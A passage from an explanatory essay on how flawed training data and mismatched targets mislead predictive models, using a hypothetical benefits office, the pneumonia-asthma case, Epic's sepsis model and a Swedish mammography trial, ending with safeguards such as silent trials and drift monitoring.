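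(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

The loss, *L*, measures how bad a single answer is. In the simplest version, it is 0 if the rule's answer matches the label and 1 if it doesn't, so the average is the share of records the rule gets wrong. Logistic regression uses the negative logarithm of the probability the rule gave the recorded label. The loss is 0.9 if that probability was 40% and 4.6 if it was 1%. A wrong label on an otherwise obvious case can therefore change the rule that logistic regression learns by a lot.

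The formula measures error against the label, not against what really happened, so if enough labels are wrong in the same way, the rule with the smallest error repeats the mistake.

Suppose the office has ten claims, and the gap between declared income and the income on tax records runs from 1 to 10 (in hundreds of pounds). Claims with gaps of 7 or more are labelled "overpaid". The program learns a decision tree with one question, "is the gap above *t*?", and tries values of *t* halfway between neighbouring claims. It chooses 6.5, which makes no mistakes. Now suppose a caseworker had wrongly recorded the claims with gaps of 5 and 6 as overpaid too.

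| Threshold | Mistakes with correct labels | Mistakes with claims 5 and 6 mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 4.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 5.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 1 | 3 |

The program now chooses 4.5. Its code is correct, and the new rule would score perfectly on a test against the same labels, but the office will start investigating honest people with gaps of £500 and £600.

A single wrong label on claim 2 would not have changed the threshold, because 6.5 would still make fewer mistakes than any other. Careless mistakes also tend to cancel out in a large set of records. If a tenth of the labels at every gap are wrong at random, most labels at each gap are still right, so with enough claims the best threshold stays at 6.5. But if a caseworker always records gaps of £500 and £600 as overpaid, collecting more of that caseworker's files will only reinforce the program's choice of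 4.5.

### How many labels are wrong

A test set is a collection of labelled examples that engineers keep out of training and use to grade the finished model. In 2021 many researchers still assumed that the labels in standard test sets were correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten popular test sets of images, text or sound. Their software flagged labels that differed from a trained model's predictions. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged example, or each of a random sample of them in the two largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it.

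About half of the labels that the software flagged were wrong. On average, 3.3% of the labels in the test sets were wrong, and in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, about 6% were. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the labels that the software had not flagged.

The minimum estimate of wrong labels in ImageNet was far too low. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues had a trained team relabel the same 50,000 photographs from scratch and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the photographs showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8% showed no object from any category. Some mistakes were hard for a non-specialist to spot. For example, one photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper showed a sidewinder, an almost identical snake. The team confirmed this by tracing the picture to a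 wildlife biologist in Utah.

Wrong test labels matter most if they lead someone to choose the worse model. When Northcutt and his co-authors corrected the wrong labels they had found, the ranking of models didn't change. They warned that the ranking could change if errors were more common, because larger models were better at reproducing systematic mistakes in the labels, which the uncorrected test counted as correct answers.

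Later results are mixed. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) tested 103 models on difficult ImageNet photographs and found that correcting the labels changed the models' scores more than their rankings. The best model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when correct answers missing from the original labels were also counted. The gain was only about one point in a stricter comparison, which also took away the credit the model had received for matching wrong labels.

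Rankings moved much more in a test of programs that turn ordinary questions into database queries. According to *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), correcting the labels moved 16 programs by an average of five places, and one rose from 14th to 5th. An office choosing between two models therefore can't assume that label errors affect both equally.

Its labels are probably worse than ImageNet's, too. An "overpaid" label may depend on an interview from three years ago, which is harder to recheck than a photograph. If caseworkers were quicker to write "overpaid" about some groups than others, the rule will also treat those groups worse.

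#### Relabelling

The obvious way to fix wrong labels is to have other people relabel the cases, preferably without seeing the first answer. If three raters each mislabel 10% of claims, independently of one another, the majority will be wrong on 2.8%. But as with double coding, raters who follow the same guidance can make the same mistakes.

Relabelling every record is expensive, so offices will want software to pick out the suspicious ones. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) describes a method that needs only the trained model and its training records, and checks 5,000 examples in under half a minute. Of the labels it counted as wrong, 93% really were. The data's owner can run it without handing the records to anyone else, which would suit a benefits office.

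The method relies on training fitting patterns shared by many examples before those found in only a few. This should make it good at finding an isolated mistake like the one on claim 2. But if hundreds of claims with gaps of £500 and £600 carry the same wrong label, the mistake is itself a common pattern, and I wouldn't expect the software to find it. The automated judges in *Hard or Mislabeled?* missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human found. The office should therefore also relabel a random sample of unflagged claims to estimate how many mistakes remain.

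People should still make the final decision about which labels to correct. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) corrects a dataset that labels the meanings of words in sentences. Language models flagged doubtful labels, and independent experts decided on each one by a two-out-of-three rule fixed in advance. This prevents the models being tested from deciding which answers count as correct.

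Writing the labelling guidelines once may not be enough. Volkov's team planned to finish its guidelines before applying them, but new borderline questions kept coming up, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. The team changed the guidelines several times and had to recheck photographs it had already labelled. Correcting a mistake in one dataset also may not remove it from others, because people build new datasets from old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced wrong answers in tests of language models to earlier datasets, from which developers had copied them unchanged.

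### Cases that nobody checked

Relabelling only helps with claims that have a label. Suppose the office covers two districts, North and South, each with 1,000 claimants, 5% of whom are overpaid. North's large investigation team picked 400 claims at random, while South's small team picked 40.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Really overpaid | 50 | 50 |
| Checked | 400 | 40 |
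| Found overpaid | 20 | 2 |
| Found, as a share of all claimants | 2% | 0.2% |
| Found, as a share of those checked | 5% | 5% |

If the office's database records every unchecked claim as "not overpaid", a program trained on it will learn that North is ten times worse. All 22 recorded overpayments are real, but the 78 that nobody found are recorded as "not overpaid".

Lakkaraju and colleagues named the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper. It arises when earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing, lending and financial audits.

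*Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) gives a formula for how undetected fraud lowers the recorded rate. If a case has probability *p* of being fraudulent, and fraud escapes detection with probability *η*, the records show fraud with probability (1 − *η*)*p*. When *η* is the same for everybody, all the recorded rates are too low by the same factor, so a program can still rank cases correctly. But in the example, *η* is 60% in North and 96% in South. The paper's model uses a single *η*, so it would not correct the difference between the districts.

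Leaving the unchecked claims out of training gives the right answer here, 5% in both districts, but only because both teams chose claims at random. Real investigators pick claims that look suspicious. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model the city trained on past investigations. More than half of the applicants in its training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged around 7% of beneficiaries.

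A gap that large changes what a score means. Amsterdam's model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. If the scores were accurate on the training data, the true share was 7% and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would mean a probability of at most 9%. The city could fix that by raising the threshold, but it would learn nothing about the kinds of people its investigators had never looked at.

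#### Outcomes that never happened

Someone could still find the true answer for an unchecked benefit claim, but nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan they never received. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem at a small-loans company. When a program would have rejected applicants whom the loan officers approved, repayment records showed which of them had been right. There were no such records for applicants whom the program would have approved but the officers rejected.

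Suppose loan officers approved 600 of 1,000 applicants. A program would approve 550, of whom the officers had approved 450 and rejected 100. If 45 of the 450 defaulted, the default rate among the program's choices could be anything from 8% (45/550) to 26% (145/550), depending on how many of the 100 rejected applicants would have defaulted. Approved applicants with similar records are an unreliable guide to those 100 because the officers, like the judges in the bail decisions, may have seen something that isn't on file.

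D'Amour discusses a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that randomly assigns cases to officers who see the program's advice or to officers who don't. Comparing the two groups shows whether the advice improves the officers' decisions. For a program that decides alone, the data still give only a range, though combining both groups can narrow it.

#### How a rule collects its own evidence

Acting on a rule learned from selective labels produces more records skewed the same way. Suppose the office divides next year's 440 checks in proportion to the overpayments on file, 20 in North and 2 in South. North gets 400 checks and South gets 40. If nothing else has changed, the office will find 20 and 2 overpayments again and think its rule was right.

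Sending every check to the district that looks worse is even less informative. The 440 checks would find about 22 more overpayments in North and none in South, bringing the recorded totals to 42 and 2. The apparent difference would have doubled in a year, even though nobody in either district had changed their behavior.

In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) study insurers that investigate only the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. They argue that this can make learning inconsistent, so the estimates may never converge on the true values, however many claims the insurer investigates. They propose adding some randomness to the selection. Their evidence comes from theory and simulations, not from an insurer's files, but the mechanism is simple enough that I would expect it wherever the same score determines both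 whom to investigate and what data to learn from next.

#### Random checks and weights

The best safeguard is to check some claims at random, whatever their score. The Department for Work and Pensions does this with its control group. The benefits office could use 340 of its 440 checks on claims the rule selects and the other 100 on random claims, 50 in each district.

One year of random checks would give only a rough estimate of each district's overpayment rate. If the true rate is 5%, there is an 8% chance that 50 checks in a district find no overpayments. Five years would give 250 checks per district, enough to estimate each rate with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. In the meantime, 95 of every 100 random checks would fall on people who had done nothing wrong, so the checks should burden people as little as possible. Random selection also doesn't correct investigators'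 mistakes, such as misreading joint accounts.

If the office knows how likely each claim was to be checked, it can also correct old records by giving each checked claim a weight of 1 divided by that probability. A checked claim in North then counts as 2.5 claims and one in South as 25. The weighted number of overpayments is 20 × 2.5 = 50 in North and 2 × 25 = 50 in South, and both are correct. However, large weights make the estimates unstable. If South's team had happened to find three overpayments instead of two, its estimate would have been 75.

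Weights can't help with claims that had no chance of being checked. If caseworkers never investigate pensioners, the weight for a pensioner's claim would be 1 divided by zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that this is likely when experts are confident about a group of cases and always decide them the same way. In an earlier paper, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the decision maker knew.

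When records leave something out, they may not be enough to determine a single correct answer. The method in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives one only if the recorded facts account for who was selected and every kind of case had some chance of selection. If the decision maker saw facts that weren't recorded, the method gives a range at best.

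Amsterdam tried a different kind of reweighting because its model wrongly flagged applicants with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones. Among the "investigation worthy" records, the city gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the opposite among the remaining records. This removed most of the gap in tests on earlier applications. But when the city used the model on live applications for three months in 2023, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

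The model also led to more investigations, but the rate at which they found problems was not noticeably higher, and the city shelved it that November. Lighthouse Reports could not say for certain why the bias reversed. New weights change how much each past investigation counts, but every record is still about someone a caseworker chose to investigate.

### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

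Training data can contain a misleading pattern even when none of the labels are wrong. In the best-known case, a research project in the mid-1990s tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression.

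Another program in the project learned readable if-then rules, and one of them was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true of the patients in the records because doctors usually sent people with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that had kept patients with asthma alive.

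The researchers could have corrected the neural networks for asthma, but rejected them because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, the networks might have made a similar error about pregnant women if they had also received especially intensive care.

Two decades later, Caruana and his co-authors fitted a generalised additive model to records of 14,199 of these patients. This kind of model calculates a separate risk score for each fact, such as age or temperature, and adds the scores together. Their version also scored ten pairs of facts. Doctors can look at a graph of each score, and accuracy didn't suffer, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. Asthma again appeared to lower risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason, and the original project had missed both.

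Caruana and his co-authors suggested deleting the asthma score or redrawing it by hand so that asthma raises the risk. In *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) object that this leaves the underlying problem in place. In their view, the model correctly estimated how likely a patient was to survive with normal hospital care, but its users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive at home.

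I think they are right, which makes the pneumonia case another example of selective labels. There are hardly any records of people with asthma and pneumonia being sent home, because doctors sensibly didn't send them there. Setting the asthma score to zero is therefore a guess, and so is any positive score a doctor might choose. The guess is surely safer than the score the model learned, but it comes from expert judgement, so the edited model is partly an expert rule and needs the same checks. No hospital could collect the missing records by sending randomly chosen asthma patients home.

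#### What a readable model can and can't show

Reading the model revealed the problem, which no accuracy score could have done. A model can also be readable without losing much accuracy. *EVOTER* (Shahrzad, Hodjat and Miikkulainen, 2022) produced sets of if-then rules by repeatedly combining and altering earlier sets and keeping the better ones. On heart-failure and diabetes tasks, the rules performed about as well as neural networks trained on the same data.

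Editing has also become easier with the tool presented in *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which lets an expert redraw a score and see which patients the change affects. When its developers smoothed a sudden rise in pneumonia risk between ages 81 and 87, the tool showed that the edit mostly affected women.

However, a graph can mislead if two facts usually occur together. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) generated artificial data, so they knew which facts affected the result. They trained one model on the three real causes and another in which a closely related fact replaced one of them. The typical error was 0.528 for the first model and 0.539 for the second, so it would be hard to choose between them by accuracy. Yet the second model's graphs show the result depending on a fact that has no direct effect on it.

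The pneumonia records also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which often accompany asthma. If an engineer deletes the asthma score and retrains the model, the scores for these conditions may absorb part of its effect, making the dangerous pattern harder to see. Checking the predictions for patients with asthma after every edit is better than assuming that deleting the asthma graph removed the effect.

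#### Writing down where records come from

The graphs also showed that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero and that nobody had a rate between 40 and 120. Apparently hospital staff had entered 0 whenever the heart rate was normal or nobody had measured it. Any program that treats 0 as a measured heart rate will learn some of the staff's recording habits, and it will make wrong predictions at a hospital where those habits differ.

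A sentence of documentation would have explained this. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of recommendations for medical data, calls for documenting who chose the labels, how they produced them, and which labels are at high risk of bias because they rest on individual discretion or a proxy. The benefits office should also record why it checked each claim, such as a random draw, a high score or a tip-off. Without these records, nobody can calculate the weights described above. The office has to start now, because caseworkers won't remember why they opened a file three years ago.

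### Testing records for a suspected pattern

Reading a finished model can reveal a bad pattern, but Rass and Dallinger (2025), in *Statistically Testing Training Data for Unwanted Error Patterns using Rule-Oriented Regression*, look for it in the records before training. A person states the suspected pattern as an if-then rule, such as "if gender is female then salary is low", before seeing the data. As in a medical trial, the order matters because someone who searches the records first will find some pattern, and testing it on those same records proves little.

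Words like "low" need a numerical meaning, which fuzzy logic provides by allowing a statement to be partly true. Suppose experience in a company runs from 0 to 20 years, and "low" is fully true at 0 years and becomes steadily less true until it is false at 10. Someone with four years' experience then has low experience to a degree of 0.6. If a "low" salary centres on €30,000, the rule "if experience is low then salary is low" gives 0.6 × 30,000 = 18,000 for this person.

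Each rule becomes a function *f* of this kind, and a regression combines them to predict the recorded salary *y*:

*y* = β₀ + β₁*f*₁(*x*) + β₂*f*₂(*x*) + … + error

The program chooses the weights β that minimize the sum of squared errors (the training formula with a squared loss) plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful rules to zero. A statistical test then gives each remaining rule a *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the rule contributed nothing. A very low *p*-value for a suspect rule is evidence that the pattern is in the data.

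The next step is to find the records responsible. For each record, the program divides the size of one rule's contribution by the total size of all the contributions, ignoring signs. If three rules contribute 6, −3 and 1, the first rule's share is 6/10, or 60%. The program then lists the ten records with the highest share for a person to inspect. Rass and Dallinger call this a heuristic. A high share shows only that the rule applies strongly to a record, and the record's label may still be correct.

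A test of the method used invented salary data. The script that generated the data gave women less experience and paid people with less experience lower salaries, so gender affected pay only indirectly. The software was not given this information. It generated its own list of possible rules and found "if gender is female then salary is low" to be significant.

The other results are less convincing. In a harder test, men's and women's salaries had the same average and the same spread but differently shaped distributions, so an ordinary comparison of averages would find no difference. One of the eight rules about gender that Rass and Dallinger list was significant, with a *p*-value of 0.0088. But running eight tests raises the chance of a false alarm. The usual correction, which Rass and Dallinger themselves recommend, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. That lowers the limit to about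 0.006 (0.05/8), so this rule is no longer significant.

The same problem is much worse when software generates the rules. On a dataset of house prices around Boston, the default settings produced 433 significant rules for 506 records. With simpler settings, one significant rule linked very high crime to very low prices, but only one record had both. The rules also depend on the choice of λ. In the salary data, some settings produced the direct rule about women, while others produced only several more complicated rules that implied it.

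The Boston data also show why analysts have to read the documentation first. Rass and Dallinger found that prices were very low where a variable called B was high, and took this to mean that low prices were linked to a high proportion of Black residents. The dataset's documentation defines B as 1000(*b* − 0.63)², where *b* is that proportion. B is highest, at 397, when there are no Black residents, and is 137 when all residents are Black. A high value therefore means a low proportion of Black residents, the opposite of what they assumed.

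If the benefits office suspected that its records were unfair to North, it could use the method to test the rule "if the district is North then the claim is overpaid" on the database in which unchecked claims count as clean. With 20 recorded overpayments in North and 2 in the other district, the rule would be highly significant. The regression would not show whether North's claimants or its investigators were responsible for the difference, so somebody would still have to look up how many claims each district's team had checked.

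## Trained rules that do not fit the task they are used for

Even if the benefits office corrected every label in its 20,000 old investigations and made sure they included every kind of claim, it could still end up with the wrong rule. Training finds a rule that reproduces the labels in one set of records, while the office needs a rule that helps it decide about new claims. These tasks can differ in at least five ways.

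### How accurate records produce the wrong rule

#### The wrong target

An "overpaid" label treats an extra £20 the same as an extra £900. Suppose one rule flags 100 claims and finds 30 overpayments averaging £20, while another flags 100 and finds 15 averaging £900. Judged by the labels, the first rule is twice as precise. But if each review costs £40, the first rule loses the office £3,400 and the second gains it £9,500. (Healthcare cost, a common proxy for medical need, is a target with a similar problem.)

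The timing of a target can also be wrong. Many programs that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, learn from a standard definition called Sepsis-3. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read about real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met that definition. A program that perfectly predicted when patients would meet the definition, but only three hours ahead, would usually be too late to help these clinicians.

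#### Leakage

Leakage means that training or testing uses information that won't be available when the rule is applied. For example, the office's database has a field for the date of a claimant's interview. Caseworkers interview only people they already suspect, so in old records a date in this field predicts overpayment very well. The field is always blank in a new claim, so a rule that relies on it would score very well in testing but be useless in practice.

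Leakage is common in published research. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. As of a May 2024 update, their running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had 648 papers in 30 fields. It includes papers whose authors tested a model on its training data or used test data from the wrong population.

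The total depends heavily on which fields have been searched. Reviewers found problems in 156 of 171 papers that applied machine learning to law, but in only 11 of 58 in one area of software engineering. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan say the total is probably a "vast underestimate", because systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the studies sampled.

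Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed four papers in which complex models had predicted civil wars better than logistic regression. One paper had used proxies for the outcome as inputs. Another had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, so information from the test cases reached the model. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, which nobody could have found just by reading the papers, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression.

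#### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training records for a reason that won't hold in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a program for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they thought were cancerous, so it did predict cancer. But the program was supposed to help doctors make that judgement, so it would be used on lesions they had not yet marked.

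A program trained to detect disease in X-rays can learn to rely on a hospital's mark in the corner of the image. If one hospital treats the sickest patients, the program can reduce its error by recognising that hospital's mark. The program will keep scoring well on X-rays from the same hospitals, but it may fail at a new hospital with a different mark.

#### Underspecification

Sometimes the records can't settle which of several rules is right. In the office's learned rule, a new bank account had a weight of 0.7. Suppose that in the past everyone who changed accounts had to send a paper form, and nobody else did. If *a* is 1 for a new account and *b* is 1 for a paper form, the rule adds

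*w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*

to each score. Since *a* always equals *b* in the old records, only the sum of the weights matters. Weights of 0.7 and 0, or 0 and 0.7, give identical scores on every past claim.

Then the office moves the form online. A claim with high rent and a new bank account still gets a probability of 11% from the first pair of weights but only 6% from the second, a difference that no test on the old records could have shown.

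D'Amour and his co-authors call a training process underspecified when it can return many rules that test equally well but may behave differently elsewhere. They trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets a model's starting weights. The models scored similarly on ordinary tests, but their scores varied on tests that imitated practical difficulties. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

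Surgical ink is a different problem from underspecification. Using the ink improves the test score, so careful training will tend to pick it up every time. With underspecification, one of the rules that score equally well may be sound, and the developer picks or misses it by chance. Choosing the sound rule need not reduce accuracy.

#### Distribution shift

A rule can also be right about the cases it was learned from and then be used on different ones. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the American medical software company Epic Systems, warns hospital staff about patients who may be developing sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts as COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first case to 21% three weeks after it. The number of daily alerts rose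 by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

The share was higher partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so their remaining patients were sicker. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. But hospitals had designed their response to these alerts around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert could prompt the wrong care for a patient with COVID-19.

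### What happened to the Epic sepsis model

Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had evaluated it properly. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an external validation, which is a test on cases from somewhere other than where the developer got its data. The test used 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes, and a score of 6 or more counted as an alert.

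| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, so its recall (sensitivity, in medicine) was 33%. It raised an alert in 18% of stays, and 12% of those alerts were correct, while 7% of all stays involved sepsis. Doctors had already given many of the sepsis patients antibiotics promptly. The model correctly flagged only 183 patients who had not received them promptly, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

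Epic's sepsis prediction tool had an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because it used a different definition of sepsis. But the tool's target was sepsis that doctors had already recognised, and hospitals wanted help with the cases doctors were missing.

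This target also encouraged leakage, because the first version used antibiotics as an input. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the timing mattered in 77,582 stays at the same medical centre.

| Predictions counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
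| Before staff ordered any related test or treatment | 0.47 |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Some decline is unavoidable because less is known about a patient early in a stay. Still, in 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a related test or treatment before the patient met the criteria, and an alert after that order gave them little new information.

The model was also less accurate at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to a comparison of nine hospitals described in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

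#### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version that each hospital can adjust using its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version's from 0.82 to 0.92. The new version's range was still 0.80 to 0.90 when counting only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so the leakage problem seems much smaller.

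With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, and staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected.

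In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) calculated the AUC in two ways for the same 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. It was 0.86 when they counted each stay once and 0.62 when they counted every prediction. The first method takes a sepsis patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset, which discards any false alarms earlier in the stay. Counting every prediction gave 24 false alerts for each true one. These hospitals had not adjusted the model to their own patients, which may partly explain why it did worse than in the four-system study.

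Hospitals often mute repeated alerts for several hours. When Tuttle and her co-authors simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, apparently because an early false alarm silenced a later correct one. Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the burden of alerts, but a hospital should first test on its own records how many useful alerts it would lose.

### A rule tested in its real use

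These studies all measured how well scores predicted sepsis, but none could show whether the alerts helped patients. A randomised trial can answer that kind of question. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the AI group, a program assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot possible cancers. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

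| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI detected a larger share of cancers without raising more false alarms, and it reduced the work of reading scans. The main outcome was the number of cancers that appeared between screenings, which matters more to patients than agreement with a radiologist. That number was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they could.

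The published rates imply that screening detected about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, in groups of about 53,000 women each. Even if the number of cancers found between screenings had not fallen, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, some of which might never have caused harm. However, sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for the earliest, non-invasive kind, so the extra cancers are less likely to have been mostly harmless.

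The trial is encouraging but indirect evidence for other populations. The gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities, so a country with a different mix of these might see a similar benefit. A different program or different X-ray machines could change the result. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so a comparison with two readers is not the relevant one there. The trial also tested radiologists working with AI, so it provides little evidence about a program working alone.

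Precision would also fall where cancer is rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. It was about 30% in the trial, where about 8 in 1,000 women had cancer, and would be about 18% where 4 in 1,000 do.

### Safeguards in order of use

#### A written statement of intended use

Before training a rule, the office should write down what the rule is for, whom it covers, when it runs and what happens at each score. It might write, "On the day a working-age adult submits a claim, the rule estimates the probability of an overpayment above £100, and a caseworker reviews any claim scoring above 15%." An engineer can then check whether each input exists on that day. The interview date doesn't exist yet, so the rule can't use it.

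Kapoor and Narayanan offer a similar check, a "model info sheet" on which scientists justify in writing why their results are free of leakage. A written statement also makes later changes of use visible. HMRC's move from absences in the past 12 months to absences in the past five years would have immediately contradicted such a statement.

#### New sites and later dates

A randomly chosen test set comes from the same branches and years as the training data, so it contains the same shortcuts. The office should train on older claims, test on newer ones and keep all the claims from at least one branch out of training.

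D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test that engineers can add to this. They can compare results between groups, change the test data (by adding noise to images, for example), or compare pairs of cases that differ in one detail, as in the paired tests for coded rules. To check for underspecification, they can train ten copies of the model with different random seeds. If the copies give the same results on the old claims but different results for the new branch, the records aren't enough to determine what the rule should be.

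#### A silent trial

In a silent trial, the rule runs on real cases as they arrive, but the people making decisions don't see its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a program that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. The program's AUC fell from 0.90 in testing on old images to 0.50 in the silent trial, where it marked every kidney as needing surgery.

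The new patients were younger, and the balance between left and right kidneys had changed. Adjusting the model for both barely helped. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85. The researchers had used the trial's data to find this fix, so they needed fresh cases to confirm it. After they retrained the model, it reached an AUC of 0.91 or 0.92, depending on the version, in a second silent trial.

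A silent trial, in which staff don't see the model's output, also keeps that output from affecting the labels. Once doctors see a sepsis alert, they may order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that researchers use to grade the alert. An alert can therefore help to make itself look correct. But a silent trial can't show whether people would use the output well. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review, leaves that question to studies in which staff see the output and researchers measure what changes.

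#### Drift monitoring with a stopping threshold

After launch, the office should track the inputs, the share of claims flagged and the results of reviews. It should also decide beforehand what result will make it pause the rule. Suppose it receives 200 claims a week and normally flags 5%, or ten. If nothing has changed, a week with 20 or more flags should happen by chance only about once in seven years, so 20 is a reasonable point to pause the rule and investigate.

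The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with alerts stayed at 9% or 10% for the eight weeks before the first case and reached 15% two weeks after it. A hospital with this pattern would have paused its alerts sooner if it had set a limit of 12% on that share.

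Pausing can also do harm, so staff need an agreed alternative, such as their previous screening method. Counting flags also misses some failures. If the rule still flags ten claims a week but they are the wrong claims, only the results of reviews and random checks will reveal it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how healthcare organisations monitor or retire their models.

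#### Referral of unusual cases

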